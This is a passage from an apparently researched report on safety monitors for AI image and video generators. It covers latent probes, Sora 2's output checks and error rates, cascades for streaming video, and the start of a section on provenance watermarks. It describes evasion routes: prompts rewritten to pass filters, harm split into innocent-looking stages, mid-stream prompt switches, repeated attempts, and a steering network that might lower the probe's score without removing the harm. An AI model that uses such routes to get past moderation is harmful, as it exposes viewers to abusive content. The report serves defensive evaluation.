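| | FlowGuard | InGuard | CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the detector reads | Rough preview of the current latent | Estimate of the finished latent | Effect of the prompt on internal activations |
| Point of decision in the main test | 40% of steps | 44% to 50% of steps | 30% of steps |
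| What it tries to detect | Unsafe finished image | Unsafe finished image | Unsafe request |
| Work for a new generator | Fit a new linear map | Train a new detector | Train a small detector for each kind of harm |

These monitors can't be ranked by their scores, because the researchers also disagree about what is unsafe. FlowGuard's instructions for labelling training images say to mark a picture unsafe if there is any reasonable doubt, and its examples of unsafe prompts include one for two people kissing passionately. InGuard counts suggestive pictures as safe unless they are explicit.

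Within each study, waiting longer improves accuracy. CSTI's recall at a 5% false-positive rate was 88% for nudity and 85% for violence when it used step 5 alone, and averaged 94.5% when it used all three steps. InGuard loses very little accuracy by deciding halfway through generation, so most of the useful evidence of pornography and gore seems to have appeared by then.

That may not hold for other kinds of harm. None of the three studies tested a category like wrongdoing, where OpenAI's system did worst. A diagram with dangerous instructions depends on small text, which would be illegible in a 128-by-128-pixel preview even before a filter removed the fine detail.

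The computing saved also depends on how many requests are harmful. It is roughly the share of requests that the monitor rightly stops, multiplied by the share of steps it skips. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 0.1% of them harmful, and its monitor catches 95% of those, skips 70% of the steps and has a false-positive rate of 5%. The monitor would stop 950 harmful images and almost 50,000 harmless ones. Stopping the harmful images would save less than 0.07% of the service's computing, before subtracting the computing used to run the monitor a million times. If half of all requests were harmful, as in a concentrated attack, the saving would be about a third.

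These detectors are therefore too inaccurate to stop images on their own in an ordinary service. They would be better suited to a cascade like the one on Claude, in which a slower, more accurate monitor judges the images they flag. That monitor could judge a decoded estimate of the image halfway through generation, which would keep most of the saving in computing that the service would lose by waiting for the finished picture. None of the three studies tests this arrangement.

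A monitor can also change the picture instead of stopping it, which makes a false alarm less disruptive for the user. InGuard does this before generation by altering the numbers that represent a risky prompt. Depending on the generator, this made 30% to 68% of the unsafe images safe, for example by adding clothes or turning a bloody scene into a medical one. It also changed the meaning of 1% to 8% of the harmless images from flagged requests.

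Han and Lee make the change during generation. At regular intervals, a probe scores an estimate of the finished latent, and a small network chooses how strongly to intervene, from 0 (not at all) to 1. The system then weakens the part of the generator's prediction where the effects of the prompt and a known unsafe concept point in the same direction. Training rewards the network for lowering the probe's score and penalises large changes. The network might learn to lower the score without removing the harm, so Han and Lee also use NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation model to score the finished pictures during training. A service that steered images this way would have the same reason to check the final picture with a monitor not used in training.

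## How is a finished video checked?

A video is a series of still images, usually with sound, so a service can check it with the image and speech monitors it already has. The service typically runs an image classifier on a sample of the frames and a text classifier on a transcript of the sound. It may also have one model describe the scene and another compare the description with the policy. It then combines the verdicts and delivers the video only if it passes. A service that streams a video chunk by chunk has to decide earlier.

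### From single frames to a reasoning monitor

The safety checks on OpenAI's first public video generator relied heavily on single frames. The *Sora System Card* (2024) describes classifiers that scanned two frames per second for child safety and one per second for deceptive election content. If they judged a clip unsafe, the system withheld it. OpenAI also saw an advantage in video taking at least a few seconds to generate, because more precise checks can run during that time without adding to the wait. That time can be used to check the prompt and uploaded material, but not the finished frames.

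Sora 2, released in September 2025, generated sound as well as pictures, and its output check covered frames, transcripts and scene descriptions. OpenAI also added a monitor model trained to reason about the content policies from several kinds of input. It ran after generation, alongside separate classifiers for child sexual abuse material. The system applied stricter thresholds to users who might be under 18 and to videos in Sora's public feed.

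OpenAI doesn't explain how the system combined the verdicts. The simplest rule is to block a clip if any check flags it, which raises recall but also increases false alarms. If the checks on frames, transcript and description each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless clips, and their errors were independent, this rule would block almost 3% of harmless clips.

### Sora 2's error rates

OpenAI measured the first Sora's checks in sequence. On a test of nudity and suggestive content, the input filters stopped 97.25% of violating samples, and the input and output checks together stopped 97.59%. The test had only about 200 samples per category, so the output check caught roughly one violation that the input filters had missed. Too few violations reached the output check to estimate its recall.

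The test for Sora 2 avoided this problem by using clips from the "helpful-only" version of the model. OpenAI sorted the prompts by policy area, graded the resulting clips and turned them into an automated test of the output checks:

| Category | Violating clips caught (recall) | Harmless clips passed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
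| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

The self-harm row has the highest recall and the most false alarms, which is consistent with a low threshold. But thresholds can't explain why the checks did better on extremism than on violence by both measures. Either extremism is easier to recognise or the test clips for it were easier.

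The false-positive rates range from 0.89% for extremism to 5.4% for self-harm. If one clip in a thousand contained forbidden violence, only about 3% of the clips flagged for violence would actually contain it. For extremism, the same assumption gives about 10%. Ordinary users would probably see fewer false alarms than this, because the harmless clips in the test seem to have come from prompts written to provoke violations. A false alarm on a finished video also wastes the computation used to generate the whole clip and the time the user spent waiting for it.

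OpenAI doesn't publish the number of clips in each category. If each category had 300 violating clips, the gap between 95.10% and 96.82% could easily be due to chance. The table has no row for fraud or for child sexual abuse material, although the system had classifiers for both. It also doesn't separate the results for frames, transcripts and descriptions, so outsiders can't tell how many violations the system would have missed without the sound.

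### What replaced Sora

Sora 2's monitor no longer protects a consumer product. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down, a decision that Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) linked to Sora's heavy use of computing. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the website and app closed on April 26, and the company set developers' access to end on September 24. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company has considered bringing it back.

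Google has continued to release video models but discloses less about how it checks their output. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) mentions "advanced production filters", testing by specialist red teams and a watermark, but gives no error rates. Google also held back a feature that changes what people in a video say while it studied how to offer it safely. Vercel, which gives developers access to the model, says the filters apply to both prompts and generated videos and vary by region. Clips have also become longer. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a version in November that generates up to 15 seconds at a time.

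### Harm between the sampled frames

A monitor that samples frames can miss something that appears only briefly. Suppose a clip has N frames, the monitor checks k of them, and the harmful material occupies d frames in a row at a random position. Each checked frame then has a chance of about d / N of being harmful. The chance that at least one of them is harmful can't be greater than the sum of the k separate chances:

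P(the sample includes a harmful frame) ≤ k · d / N

If the monitor checks 8 of 160 frames and the harmful burst lasts 8 frames, the chance of sampling a harmful frame is at most 8 · 8 / 160, or 40%. Evenly spaced samples reach this limit, because they are 20 frames apart and the burst covers 8 of every 20 possible positions. Choosing the 8 frames at random lowers the chance to about 34%, because some may fall close together. If a harmful frame is sampled, the classifier still has to recognise it.

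The same formula works with time instead of frames. The first Sora's child-safety check sampled two frames per second, or one every half second. At that rate, anything visible for at least half a second will appear in a sample, but an image shown for a tenth of a second has only a 20% chance of appearing.

Checking every frame would close this gap, but it would take 20 times as much computing in the example above, and each extra frame could trigger a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless frames and its errors were independent, it would flag about 0.8% of harmless clips when checking 8 frames and 15% when checking all 160. Errors on neighbouring frames tend to cluster, so the real increase would be smaller.

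Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, measured how much checking every frame would help. They generated 97-frame clips and applied an older image classifier, Q16, to eight frames of each. A clip passed if all eight scores were below a threshold. A language model that can read images then looked at eight frames in order and judged whether the clip as a whole was harmful.

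The frame check passed 107 clips that the language model judged harmful. When the researchers ran Q16 on all 97 frames of these clips, it flagged at least one frame in 35 of them. Sampling more frames would therefore have caught at most about a third of the missed clips, and at the same threshold it would have flagged at least as many harmless clips as before.

### Harm that depends on the order of frames

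The 72 remaining clips show a different weakness. A film of a pickpocket at work can look like someone returning a wallet when it is played backwards. Both versions contain the same frames, so a monitor that ignores their order can't tell them apart.

This can be proved in a line. Let s(f_t) be the risk score of frame t. A monitor that blocks a clip because of its worst frame computes

b(V) = max(s(f_1), s(f_2), …, s(f_T))

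Shuffling a clip's frames changes the order of their scores but not the highest score, so a monitor that uses only the highest score gives both versions the same verdict. The same is true if the monitor uses only the average score. If the original is harmful but the shuffled version is harmless, a monitor that correctly passes the shuffled version must also pass the original. Changing the threshold or using a better image classifier can't fix this as long as the monitor combines the scores in this way.

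The proof applies only to monitors that use every frame. If a monitor samples frames at fixed positions, shuffling can change which frames it samples. The proof also doesn't cover video networks that record each frame's position, though they may still make little use of that information. Cao, Guo and colleagues tested one such network, X-CLIP, which scores how well a video matches a description. On 168 real clips of people in motion, its average score was 0.2429 with the frames in their original order and 0.2430 after shuffling.

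To check that people really see harm in such clips, the researchers showed 61 of the harmful clips and 64 harmless ones to 110 participants. Each participant saw the material in only one form and rated how harmful it was from 0 to 100. A rating above 50 counted as a decision to block:

| What participants saw | Harmful clips blocked | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Video in its original order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
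| Eight still frames | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

People recognised most of the harm from eight stills, so for this kind of violation a monitor may not need many more frames, but it needs to judge them together and in sequence. When the researchers showed a modern language model 29 of the clips that had passed on every frame, one frame at a time, it flagged only 24% of them.

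These clips are easy to produce from suitable prompts. The study used 52 prompts from a public benchmark that describe a harmful action as a series of innocent-looking stages. With the prompts unaltered, 12.5% of the clips were harmful and passed the frame check, and 32.7% of the prompts produced such a clip at least once in four attempts. Of 71 other prompts, where the danger depended on context instead of a sequence of actions, none produced such a clip unaltered. The gap therefore affects one type of harm, and the benchmark doesn't measure how common that type is in ordinary use.

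The 32.7% rate is also uncertain because the researchers set Q16's threshold using only 30 harmless clips. Other samples of that size could have put the rate anywhere between 27% and 62%. They built their monitor from open software and did not test any company's system. Sora 2's scene descriptions may have preserved the order of events, since a sentence such as "a man takes a wallet from a bag" describes an action that no single frame shows. Captioning each frame separately would lose that information. OpenAI published no test of whether its monitor detected changes in order.

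An order-aware monitor looks feasible but is not yet proven. The language model that judged the clips scored the original as more harmful than its shuffled version about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers had used the same model to select the harmful clips, which biases the result in its favour, and they did not measure how many ordinary videos it would wrongly block.

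### SafeWatch and its choice of frames

Some monitors are built specifically for video. In *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024), a small network first divides the video into events, and the monitor takes one frame from each. A long, unchanging scene then uses only one frame, while a brief but distinct event still gets its own. The method depends on the network detecting each event. If it treats a theft filmed in one continuous shot as a single event, the monitor gets only one frame, which can't show the sequence of actions.

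The main 8-billion-parameter model compares the frames with a written policy. Such models can give a rule more or less weight depending on its position in a long list. SafeWatch processes each rule separately and in parallel, so the order makes no difference and the check is faster. For each rule, it also keeps only the most relevant parts of the frames. Discarding up to 90% of the visual data reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

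Chen and colleagues collected 2 million videos, both real and AI-generated, covering six categories of harm. Several AI models exchanged responses about each label until they agreed, and people checked samples. Their monitor, SafeWatch, was 72.6% accurate on the real test videos and 72.0% on the generated ones, compared with 43.4% and 44.8% for GPT-4o. It took 3.9 seconds per video, while GPT-4o took 6.3. An answer counted as correct only if it got the category of harm right, so a service that only had to decide whether to block a video would see fewer errors.

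### SafeLens and its two stages

*SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, May 2026) describes a cascade like the ones used for text. A model with 2 billion parameters first processes the policy and frames from the video, sampled at no more than one per second. A probe then uses that model's hidden states to estimate the probability of each of seven classes (six kinds of harm and "safe"). Unlike Claude's probe, which uses the hidden states of the model that writes the answer, SafeLens's probe needs a separate model to process the video first.

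If the most likely class has a probability of at least 0.9, the probe's classification is final. Otherwise, another small model captions every sampled frame. The captions and the probe's probabilities go back to the 2-billion-parameter model, which reasons through the policy in writing before choosing a class.

The probe takes about 0.04 seconds and the slow stage about 5.02. The whole system averaged 1.76 seconds, which suggests that about a third of the test videos went to the slow stage. Claude's probe passes only 5.5% of traffic on to the next stage, but ordinary traffic probably contains far more easy cases than a test set of difficult videos.

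Nahin and colleagues tested the system on the AI-generated videos from the SafeWatch collection. The last column below is calculated from each system's accuracy on safe videos:

| System | Average accuracy over seven classes | Accuracy on abuse | Accuracy on misinformation | Safe videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLens, fast stage only | 73.1% | 52.2% | 52.0% | 12.4% |
| SafeLens, slow stage only | 76.7% | 62.3% | 77.8% | 21.6% |
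| SafeLens, both stages | 76.7% | 62.3% | 76.4% | 20.5% |
| SafeWatch | 59.5% | 30.4% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 28.3% | 16.4% | 9.2% |

The cascade matches the accuracy of the slow stage in about a third of the time. Most of the improvement over the fast stage comes from abuse and misinformation, while the share of safe videos wrongly flagged rises from 12.4% to 20.5%. This rise is hard to see in the average because "safe" is only one of the seven classes, although nearly all videos on a real service would be safe. In an extreme case from the same test, a fine-tuned version of the small model wrongly flagged 55% of safe videos and still had a higher average than GPT-5.4.

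SafeWatch scored 72.0% in its own study but 59.5% here, partly because the two studies grouped harmless videos differently. Chen and colleagues included harmless videos within each category of harm, so a monitor could raise its score for "violence" by correctly passing a harmless clip. Nahin and colleagues put all harmless videos in a separate class.

They also found mislabelled videos in the SafeWatch training data. They estimated whether each publicly available example helped or hurt a model's performance, and kept about 48,000, or 2.4% of the original 2 million. This suggests that careful selection can make up for a much smaller training set. However, their test labels came from the same collection, so some measured errors may be labelling errors.

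Both monitors check only what is visible, so a service would still need a separate check for a harmless picture with a threatening voice-over. Neither study reports a test on shuffled videos. SafeLens can compare frames in sequence, but it samples only one frame per second, so it may capture just one frame of a punch or a shove.

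## Can live generated video be stopped before viewers see harm?

Some newer services show a video while still generating it, so the viewer can change what happens next. Google opened one of them, Genie 4, to its AI Ultra subscribers in November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). It generates interactive worlds with sound. *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that users can add objects or change the weather by typing further prompts while they explore.

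A monitor can't wait for a live video to finish before checking it. In *Building Interactive AI Characters Responsibly*, McDowell (2026) writes about the live characters offered by the video company Runway: "By the time a problem is detected, the user has already experienced it." McDowell concludes that safety systems have to predict problems as well as react to them. However, a generator must compute each piece of video before anyone can see it, which leaves a short time to check it.

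### How a generator releases video in chunks

Runway's *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026) describes how to convert a generator that works on all the frames together into one that generates video live. Runway first retrains the generator so that each frame depends only on earlier frames. It then trains a faster model to imitate the retrained generator in a few noise-removal steps.

Self-Forcing, the generator that Cao and colleagues used for most of *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, follows the same principle but produces a chunk of frames at a time:

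(z_t, S_t) = G(ε_t, c, S_(t−1))

Here G is the generator, ε_t is the initial noise for chunk t, c is the prompt and z_t is the chunk's finished latent. S_t is the generator's memory of the video so far. A decoder turns z_t into frames, and the service shows them immediately. The first chunk has 9 frames and each later chunk has 12, or three quarters of a second of video.

Every chunk depends on the memory, so harm tends to persist once it appears. In the streams that turned harmful, about 92% of the chunks from the first harmful one onward were harmful. A check on the finished clip could still prevent it from being shared, but the person who requested the clip would already have seen it.

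### Counting the harmful frames

Cao and colleagues therefore measure exposure by adding up the harmful frames in the chunks that the viewer sees. If ν is the first harmful chunk, h_t is the number of harmful frames in chunk t, and τ is the chunk at which the monitor stops the stream, then

E = h_ν + h_(ν+1) + … + h_(τ−1)

The monitor withholds chunk τ, so that chunk's frames don't count toward exposure. If the monitor stops the stream at or before the first harmful chunk, exposure is zero. If it never stops the stream, the sum runs to the last chunk.

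For example, suppose a stream turns harmful partway through its fourth chunk:

| Chunk | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 9 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Harmful frames | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A monitor that withholds chunk 4 has an exposure of 0. One that stops the stream at chunk 5 has an exposure of 5, and one that stops it at chunk 6 has an exposure of 17. A check on the finished clip has an exposure of 41, even if its verdict is correct.

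A monitor that stopped every stream at the first chunk would also score zero on exposure, so the score means little without the share of harmless streams the monitor interrupts. The score also gives every harmful frame the same weight, however disturbing the frame is.

### A probe that chooses which chunks to check

The monitor is a cascade, like those for text. A probe scores every chunk, and only the suspicious ones go on to be checked by a video-language model, which can answer questions about a short clip.

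The probe reads the hidden state from the tenth of the generator's 30 blocks of layers at the last noise-removal step, before the decoder runs. Cao and colleagues also considered reading the finished latent, but a linear probe separated harmful from harmless chunks better using the hidden state. The area under the curve was 0.860 for the hidden state and 0.748 for the latent, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

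If a chunk's score is below the threshold, the service decodes and shows it. If the score reaches the threshold, the service decodes the chunk but holds it back while the video-language model checks it. The stream ends if that model classifies the chunk as harmful and continues otherwise. As in the text cascades, the probe can have a low threshold, because a false alarm adds only one extra check and a short delay.

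Since the order of frames can make a clip harmful, Cao and colleagues trained the probe to score harmful chunks higher than the same chunks with their frames shuffled. This made its scores more sensitive to order but did not reliably reduce exposure. They suggest that a chunk, at three quarters of a second, is too short for the order of its frames to matter much. Judging frames together did help in the second stage. Replacing the video-language model there with image classifiers that checked about the same number of frames raised exposure from 2.35 frames to 8.26.

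### What the threshold guarantees

The threshold can come from a set of harmless streams. The operator records the highest score that each stream reaches at any point and sorts these maxima from lowest to highest. With n streams and a chosen limit α, the threshold is the maximum at position k:

k = (n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 streams and a limit of 5%, k is 95. If a new harmless stream comes from the same mix of material, its maximum score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks among the old and new maxima, so the chance that it ranks above the 95th old maximum is at most 5%. The method needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

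The guarantee covers only whether a harmless stream ever triggers the probe. It doesn't limit viewers' exposure to harm, because the calculation uses no harmful streams, and it doesn't limit how many checks one stream can trigger. It may also fail if users request material that differs from the calibration set.

Even with the same material, the limit on false alarms holds only on average across many possible calibration sets. In one test with 112 calibration streams and a 1% limit, the probe flagged 3.5% of new harmless streams. The video-language model cleared all the flagged streams, so viewers would have noticed only a delay.

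For their main comparison, Cao and colleagues chose thresholds with the aim of checking about five frames per harmless stream. They set the thresholds on half of the streams, measured the results on the other half, then swapped the halves.

### The test on 599 streams

The test used 374 prompts for harmful video and 225 for harmless video. The harmful prompts asked for pornography, violence, disturbing imagery or a dangerous sequence of actions, and about half of them opened with an innocent scene. The exposure figures are averages over the 374 harmful prompts:

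| Defence | Harmful frames shown, out of 81 | Frames checked per harmless stream | Harmless streams interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Image moderator, 2 frames per second | 12.10 | 11.0 | 0.9% |
| Image moderator, 16 frames per second | 9.36 | 80.3 | 1.3% |
| Video-language model on every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 | 1.8% |
| Video-language model on random chunks | 37.20 | 4.8 | 0.9% |
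| Probe alone | 6.61 | 0 | 4.4% |
| Probe and video-language model | 2.35 | 5.3 | 0.4% |

The cascade removes about 95% of the exposure, and on harmless streams it does a fifteenth as much checking as running the video-language model on every chunk. A similar amount of random checking removes only about 20%, so most of the benefit comes from the probe's choice of chunks. Checking more chunks brings diminishing returns. Exposure falls to 1.06 at about 20 frames per harmless stream and to 0.91 at about 40, the same as when every chunk is checked.

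With the cascade, 81% of the streams from harmful prompts showed no harmful frames, though some of these would have been harmless anyway. The other 19% showed about 12 harmful frames on average, or three quarters of a second, which accounts for the overall average of 2.35.

The 2.35 figure is probably somewhat lucky. When Cao and colleagues retrained the same probe from three different random starting points, exposure was between 3.17 and 4.36 frames. They had settled on the original version before running these tests, so they did not select it for its score. But a developer who repeated the training should expect closer to three or four frames, which would still be far better than random checks.

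The image moderator was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because it inspected chunks after their release. A service could remove this disadvantage by holding each chunk until the moderator has scored it. Doing so reduced exposure at 16 frames per second from 9.36 to 7.27.

The numbers of interrupted streams are too small to rank the monitors. The cascade interrupted one harmless stream, and the video-language model interrupted four when it ran on every chunk. With one interruption in 225 streams, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.08% and 2.47%, and a popular service would need a more precise estimate.

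Dangerous sequences of actions were the hardest category. When the harm was present from the start, the cascade reduced exposure from 15.69 frames to 3.89, compared with 68.77 to 0.32 for pornography. Checking every chunk reduced exposure to dangerous sequences to 0.86 frames, so most of the exposure remaining under the cascade came from chunks that the probe had not flagged.

### What the checks cost

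The probe takes 1.8 milliseconds per chunk, about 0.1% of the time needed to generate it. The video-language model takes 322 milliseconds for each chunk it checks. It checks an average of 0.44 chunks per harmless stream, which adds about 0.14 seconds in total.

Checking time falls less on harmful streams, because the probe correctly sends many of their chunks to the second stage. On the test's mix of streams, it fell about threefold, from 1.85 to 0.56 seconds per stream. Ordinary traffic would contain far fewer harmful streams, so the reduction there should be closer to fifteenfold.

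These delays were short compared with the generator's own. In the timing test, the generator took 1.87 seconds to make each chunk, more than twice the chunk's playing time. Viewers would notice a pause more easily on a faster service. Runway's characters run at 24 frames per second, according to Runway (2026), so a 322-millisecond check would last about eight frames unless the service had buffered that much video.

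The second stage's video-language model also occupies 15.8 gigabytes of memory, more than the generator's 13.8, while the probe needs only 9 megabytes. A large service could probably share one copy of the model among many streams, since each needs it only occasionally, but Cao and colleagues did not test this.

### When a prompt filter is enough

A simple input filter did better than every monitor in the table. Cao and colleagues asked a model whether the service should refuse each prompt. This filter blocked 366 of the 374 harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. The eight it missed produced no harmful video, so exposure was zero. The filter took 0.04 seconds per prompt.

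The filter did so well because every harmful prompt in the test openly described the harm. To find harder cases, the researchers had the filter's own model rewrite the blocked prompts as neutral descriptions of what a camera would record. Within eight attempts, rewritten versions of 154 of the 366 prompts passed the filter. The new prompts also produced less harm, and exposure without a defense was 14.93 frames. The cascade reduced this to 2.59 frames, and checking every chunk reduced it to 1.67.

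A filter can also miss harm that nobody requested. The researchers wrote 509 prompts that don't name any harm, including 130 for ordinary footage of boxing matches, slaughterhouses and life-drawing classes. About 24% of the videos from those 130 prompts contained material automatically labeled as harmful. Blocking every such prompt would prevent this but also block many legitimate videos.

On the full set of 509, the cascade reduced exposure from 7.91 frames to 3.26. An image moderator working at 2 frames per second reduced it to 2.08, but checked about twice as many frames per harmless stream. Cao and colleagues explain that most of this harm can be seen in a single frame, while their probe was trained on prompts that asked for harm explicitly. Retraining the probe on part of the new set reduced exposure on the rest from 3.89 frames to between 2.64 and 2.81, while checking every chunk left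 2.03.

### When the request changes midway

The results were worst when the prompt changed during the stream. In 240 streams, the researchers switched from a harmless prompt to an unsafe one at the second or third chunk. Exposure was 10.93 frames without a defence, 9.66 with random checks and 6.63 with the cascade, so the probe's choices were only moderately better than chance.

After the switch, the generator's memory still contains the harmless opening. According to Cao and colleagues, the internal state therefore changes later than the picture, so the probe reacts late. The video-language model analyzes the picture directly, and using it to check every chunk left only 1.48 frames.

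This weakness matters because changing the scene midway is a main attraction of live video. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lets users add characters and describe new events while a world is running. A service could run its prompt filter on every new instruction and check every chunk for a few seconds after each change. The study's results suggest this would help, but the researchers did not test the two together.

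Repeated attempts also weaken the cascade. Each attempt starts from different noise and produces a different video, so the monitor has another chance to make a mistake. The cascade's total exposure per prompt rose from 2.53 frames when an attacker had one attempt to 8.28 when the attacker had up to four. When the monitor checked every chunk, exposure still rose, but only from 0.91 frames to 2.34. After stopping a stream, a service could limit further attempts with the same prompt.

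### Who decided which frames were harmful?

Labelling every frame by hand would have taken too long, so Cao and colleagues used an automatic labeller. It combined four image-based tests with the same video-language model that was the cascade's second stage. The labels were therefore likely to favour that model, because if the model failed to recognise some kind of harm, the labeller might also miss that harm and count no exposure.

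The researchers checked this in two ways. First, they relabelled the streams with SafeWatch, which shares neither training data nor underlying models with the original labeller. Second, they asked 50 people to judge 790 chunks without seeing the prompts or the automatic labels. Each chunk received at least three judgments.

| Source of the labels | No defence | Random checks | Cascade | Share of exposure left by the cascade |
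|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic labeller | 46.25 | 37.20 | 2.35 | 5% |
| SafeWatch, usual threshold | 28.84 | 21.92 | 0.66 | 2% |
| SafeWatch, lower threshold | 61.29 | 52.70 | 9.85 | 16% |
| Majority of people, 70 complete streams | 48.6 | 39.1 | 3.1 | 6% |

At the lower threshold, SafeWatch flagged the same share of harmless chunks as the automatic labeller. The cascade beats random checks by a wide margin under every set of labels, but the amount of harm it misses depends heavily on what counts as harmful. The figures from human labels are also slightly higher than a count of harmful frames alone, because they include every frame after the first harmful chunk.

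When the researchers counted arguable chunks as harmful, the automatic labeller had a precision of 96.1% and a recall of 82.8%, measured against the human majority vote. It therefore missed about one in six of the chunks that people considered harmful or arguable. When they counted arguable chunks as safe, precision fell to 81.4% and recall rose to 87.1%.

The participants judged six still frames from each chunk, not moving video, so the audit may have missed some harm that depends on motion.

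### Longer streams and other generators

Cao and colleagues also ran Self-Forcing for 21 chunks, which made streams of 249 frames, or nearly 16 seconds. Without a defense, exposure rose to 134.01 frames. The cascade reduced it to 8.78 frames while checking 6.7 frames per harmless stream, and random checks reduced it to 116.49. With a lower threshold, the cascade checked 19.7 frames per harmless stream, or about 8%, and exposure fell to 3.76 frames. The cascade checked a similar share of frames in the shorter test, but here it left a smaller proportion of the harm.

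Sixteen seconds is still short for an interactive session. With the lower threshold, the cascade interrupted one of 236 harmless streams. If that were the true rate and interruptions were independent, the cascade would end about 15% of harmless ten-minute sessions. A rate that seems low for a clip could therefore be unacceptable for a long session, although one interruption is too little evidence for a reliable forecast.

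The method also worked on LongLive, another streaming generator. The original probe and threshold reduced exposure from 50.99 frames with no defense to 2.40, compared with 41.71 for random checks and 12.48 for an image moderator at 16 frames per second. A probe retrained on LongLive's own streams reduced exposure to 3.57 frames, but with slightly fewer checks. On a second version of Self-Forcing, the original probe reduced exposure from 40.06 frames to 2.17.

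All of these generators build on the video model Wan2.1, so their hidden states are probably similar. What those hidden states mean depends on the model, so a developer would have to train a new probe for a generator with a different design. The study provides no evidence about how well that probe would work.

### Changing the scene instead of stopping it

Ending the stream is disruptive, so Cao and colleagues also tried to remove the harmful content and continue. When the probe flagged a chunk, they restored the memory from before that chunk and regenerated it, this time shifting the hidden state away from the direction that distinguishes harmful chunks from harmless ones.

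The probe's score fell below the threshold in 88% of cases, but exposure fell only from 46.25 frames to 40.74. The intervention had changed the probe's inputs but left most of the harm in the video. Switching to a safe prompt and also rewriting the recent memory reduced exposure to 36.03 frames. Checking the regenerated frames before release lowered it to 25.09, which was still far worse than stopping the stream.

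### Checks on live products

Runway has tried to prevent some problems before a conversation begins. According to McDowell, its live characters launched with restrictions that included bans on avatars of children and on unauthorised avatars of public figures. These rules limit what the generator can show, but a permitted character can still do something harmful. Under Runway's usage policy, automated systems and human reviewers also check inputs and outputs. McDowell gives no error rates for the live checks.

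Google already uses Gemini to review Genie 4's video frames as they arrive. Google staff quoted by Deutscher say the review confirms that each planned step has succeeded. They describe it as a way to keep the simulation on track, not as a safety check. A similar arrangement could look for violations, provided the review finished before the frames reached the user.

Live editing also makes input filtering harder. Decart's *Lucy 2.5* describes replacing people and changing their clothes in a video as it streams, at 30 frames per second. The service can check the text prompt in advance, but it sends out edited video while the original is still arriving. The input filter therefore also has to check video as it streams.

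Research on safeguards has only partly adapted to live video. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a January survey, judges safeguards for video generators to be far less developed than those for language models. *SANA-Streaming* (2026) presents a real-time video editor but suggests checking frames from the beginning, middle and end of each video before returning it. This would protect someone who downloads the finished video but not someone watching the edit live.

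Cao and colleagues' method is designed for live viewing, but it checks only the picture. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes interactive worlds that stream generated sound with the video. A monitor for such a service would also have to check speech and other sounds before releasing them, and a spoken threat may last longer than one chunk of three quarters of a second.

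## What do watermarks and provenance records add?

Watermarks and provenance records help people find out where content came from, while an output monitor checks whether it is forbidden. These are separate questions, since an AI-generated picture of a sunset breaks no rule and a genuine photograph of a murder may break several.

Knowing where a file came from matters most when the harm comes from deception. The same realistic video of a flood can be a film scene in one place and false news in another. In its account of Sora 2, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers can't easily detect some deceptive content because it depends so much on context, and presents provenance as a further protection. Most of that protection comes after release, when a viewer, journalist or online platform examines the file.

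*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes provenance from the general detection of AI-generated content. General detectors, such as those for synthetic speech, look for traces that generators tend to leave. Even when they are right, they usually can't show whose system made the file.

### A signed record attached to the file

The main format for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a service generates a picture, it records which system made the picture and when. It adds a hash, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the picture, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the service's public certificate and check the picture by calculating the hash again.

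A valid signature shows who issued the record and that nobody has altered the record or the picture since. It doesn't prove that the record is true, so its value depends on how trustworthy the signer is. Cameras and editing programs can sign records too, so the same format can document a real photograph.

A provenance record is easy to lose. Gowal and colleagues note that software often strips metadata by accident and that anyone can remove it on purpose. A screenshot is a new file without the old record. If a platform compresses an upload, the data changes and the old hash no longer matches, even if the platform keeps the record. Editing programs can add a new signed entry that refers to the earlier one if they support C2PA, but many don't.

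The signer can keep a copy of the record in a database for such cases. According to TechInformed, C2PA's system lets software find the stored copy through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, which is a compact description of the content. This helps only if the watermark or fingerprint survives.

### A mark inside the picture

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. Google's SynthID-Image uses two neural networks. The encoder makes small changes to the pixels of a finished image, and the decoder calculates a detection score for any image. If the score reaches a threshold, the system reports a watermark.

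Google trains the decoder to tell marked images from unmarked ones after random edits such as cropping and compression. The encoder has to make the mark detectable without people noticing it, but a stronger mark is easier both to detect and to see. The mark can also carry a payload, a string of bits that might identify the customer or the model, and a longer payload makes the task harder.

Some other watermarks have no separate detection score. The encoder writes a known sequence of bits, and the detector counts how many of the bits it reads agree with that sequence. Suppose there are 48 random bits and the detector reports a match when at least 40 agree. On an unmarked image, assume that each bit agrees with probability one half, independently of the others. The probability of a false match is then

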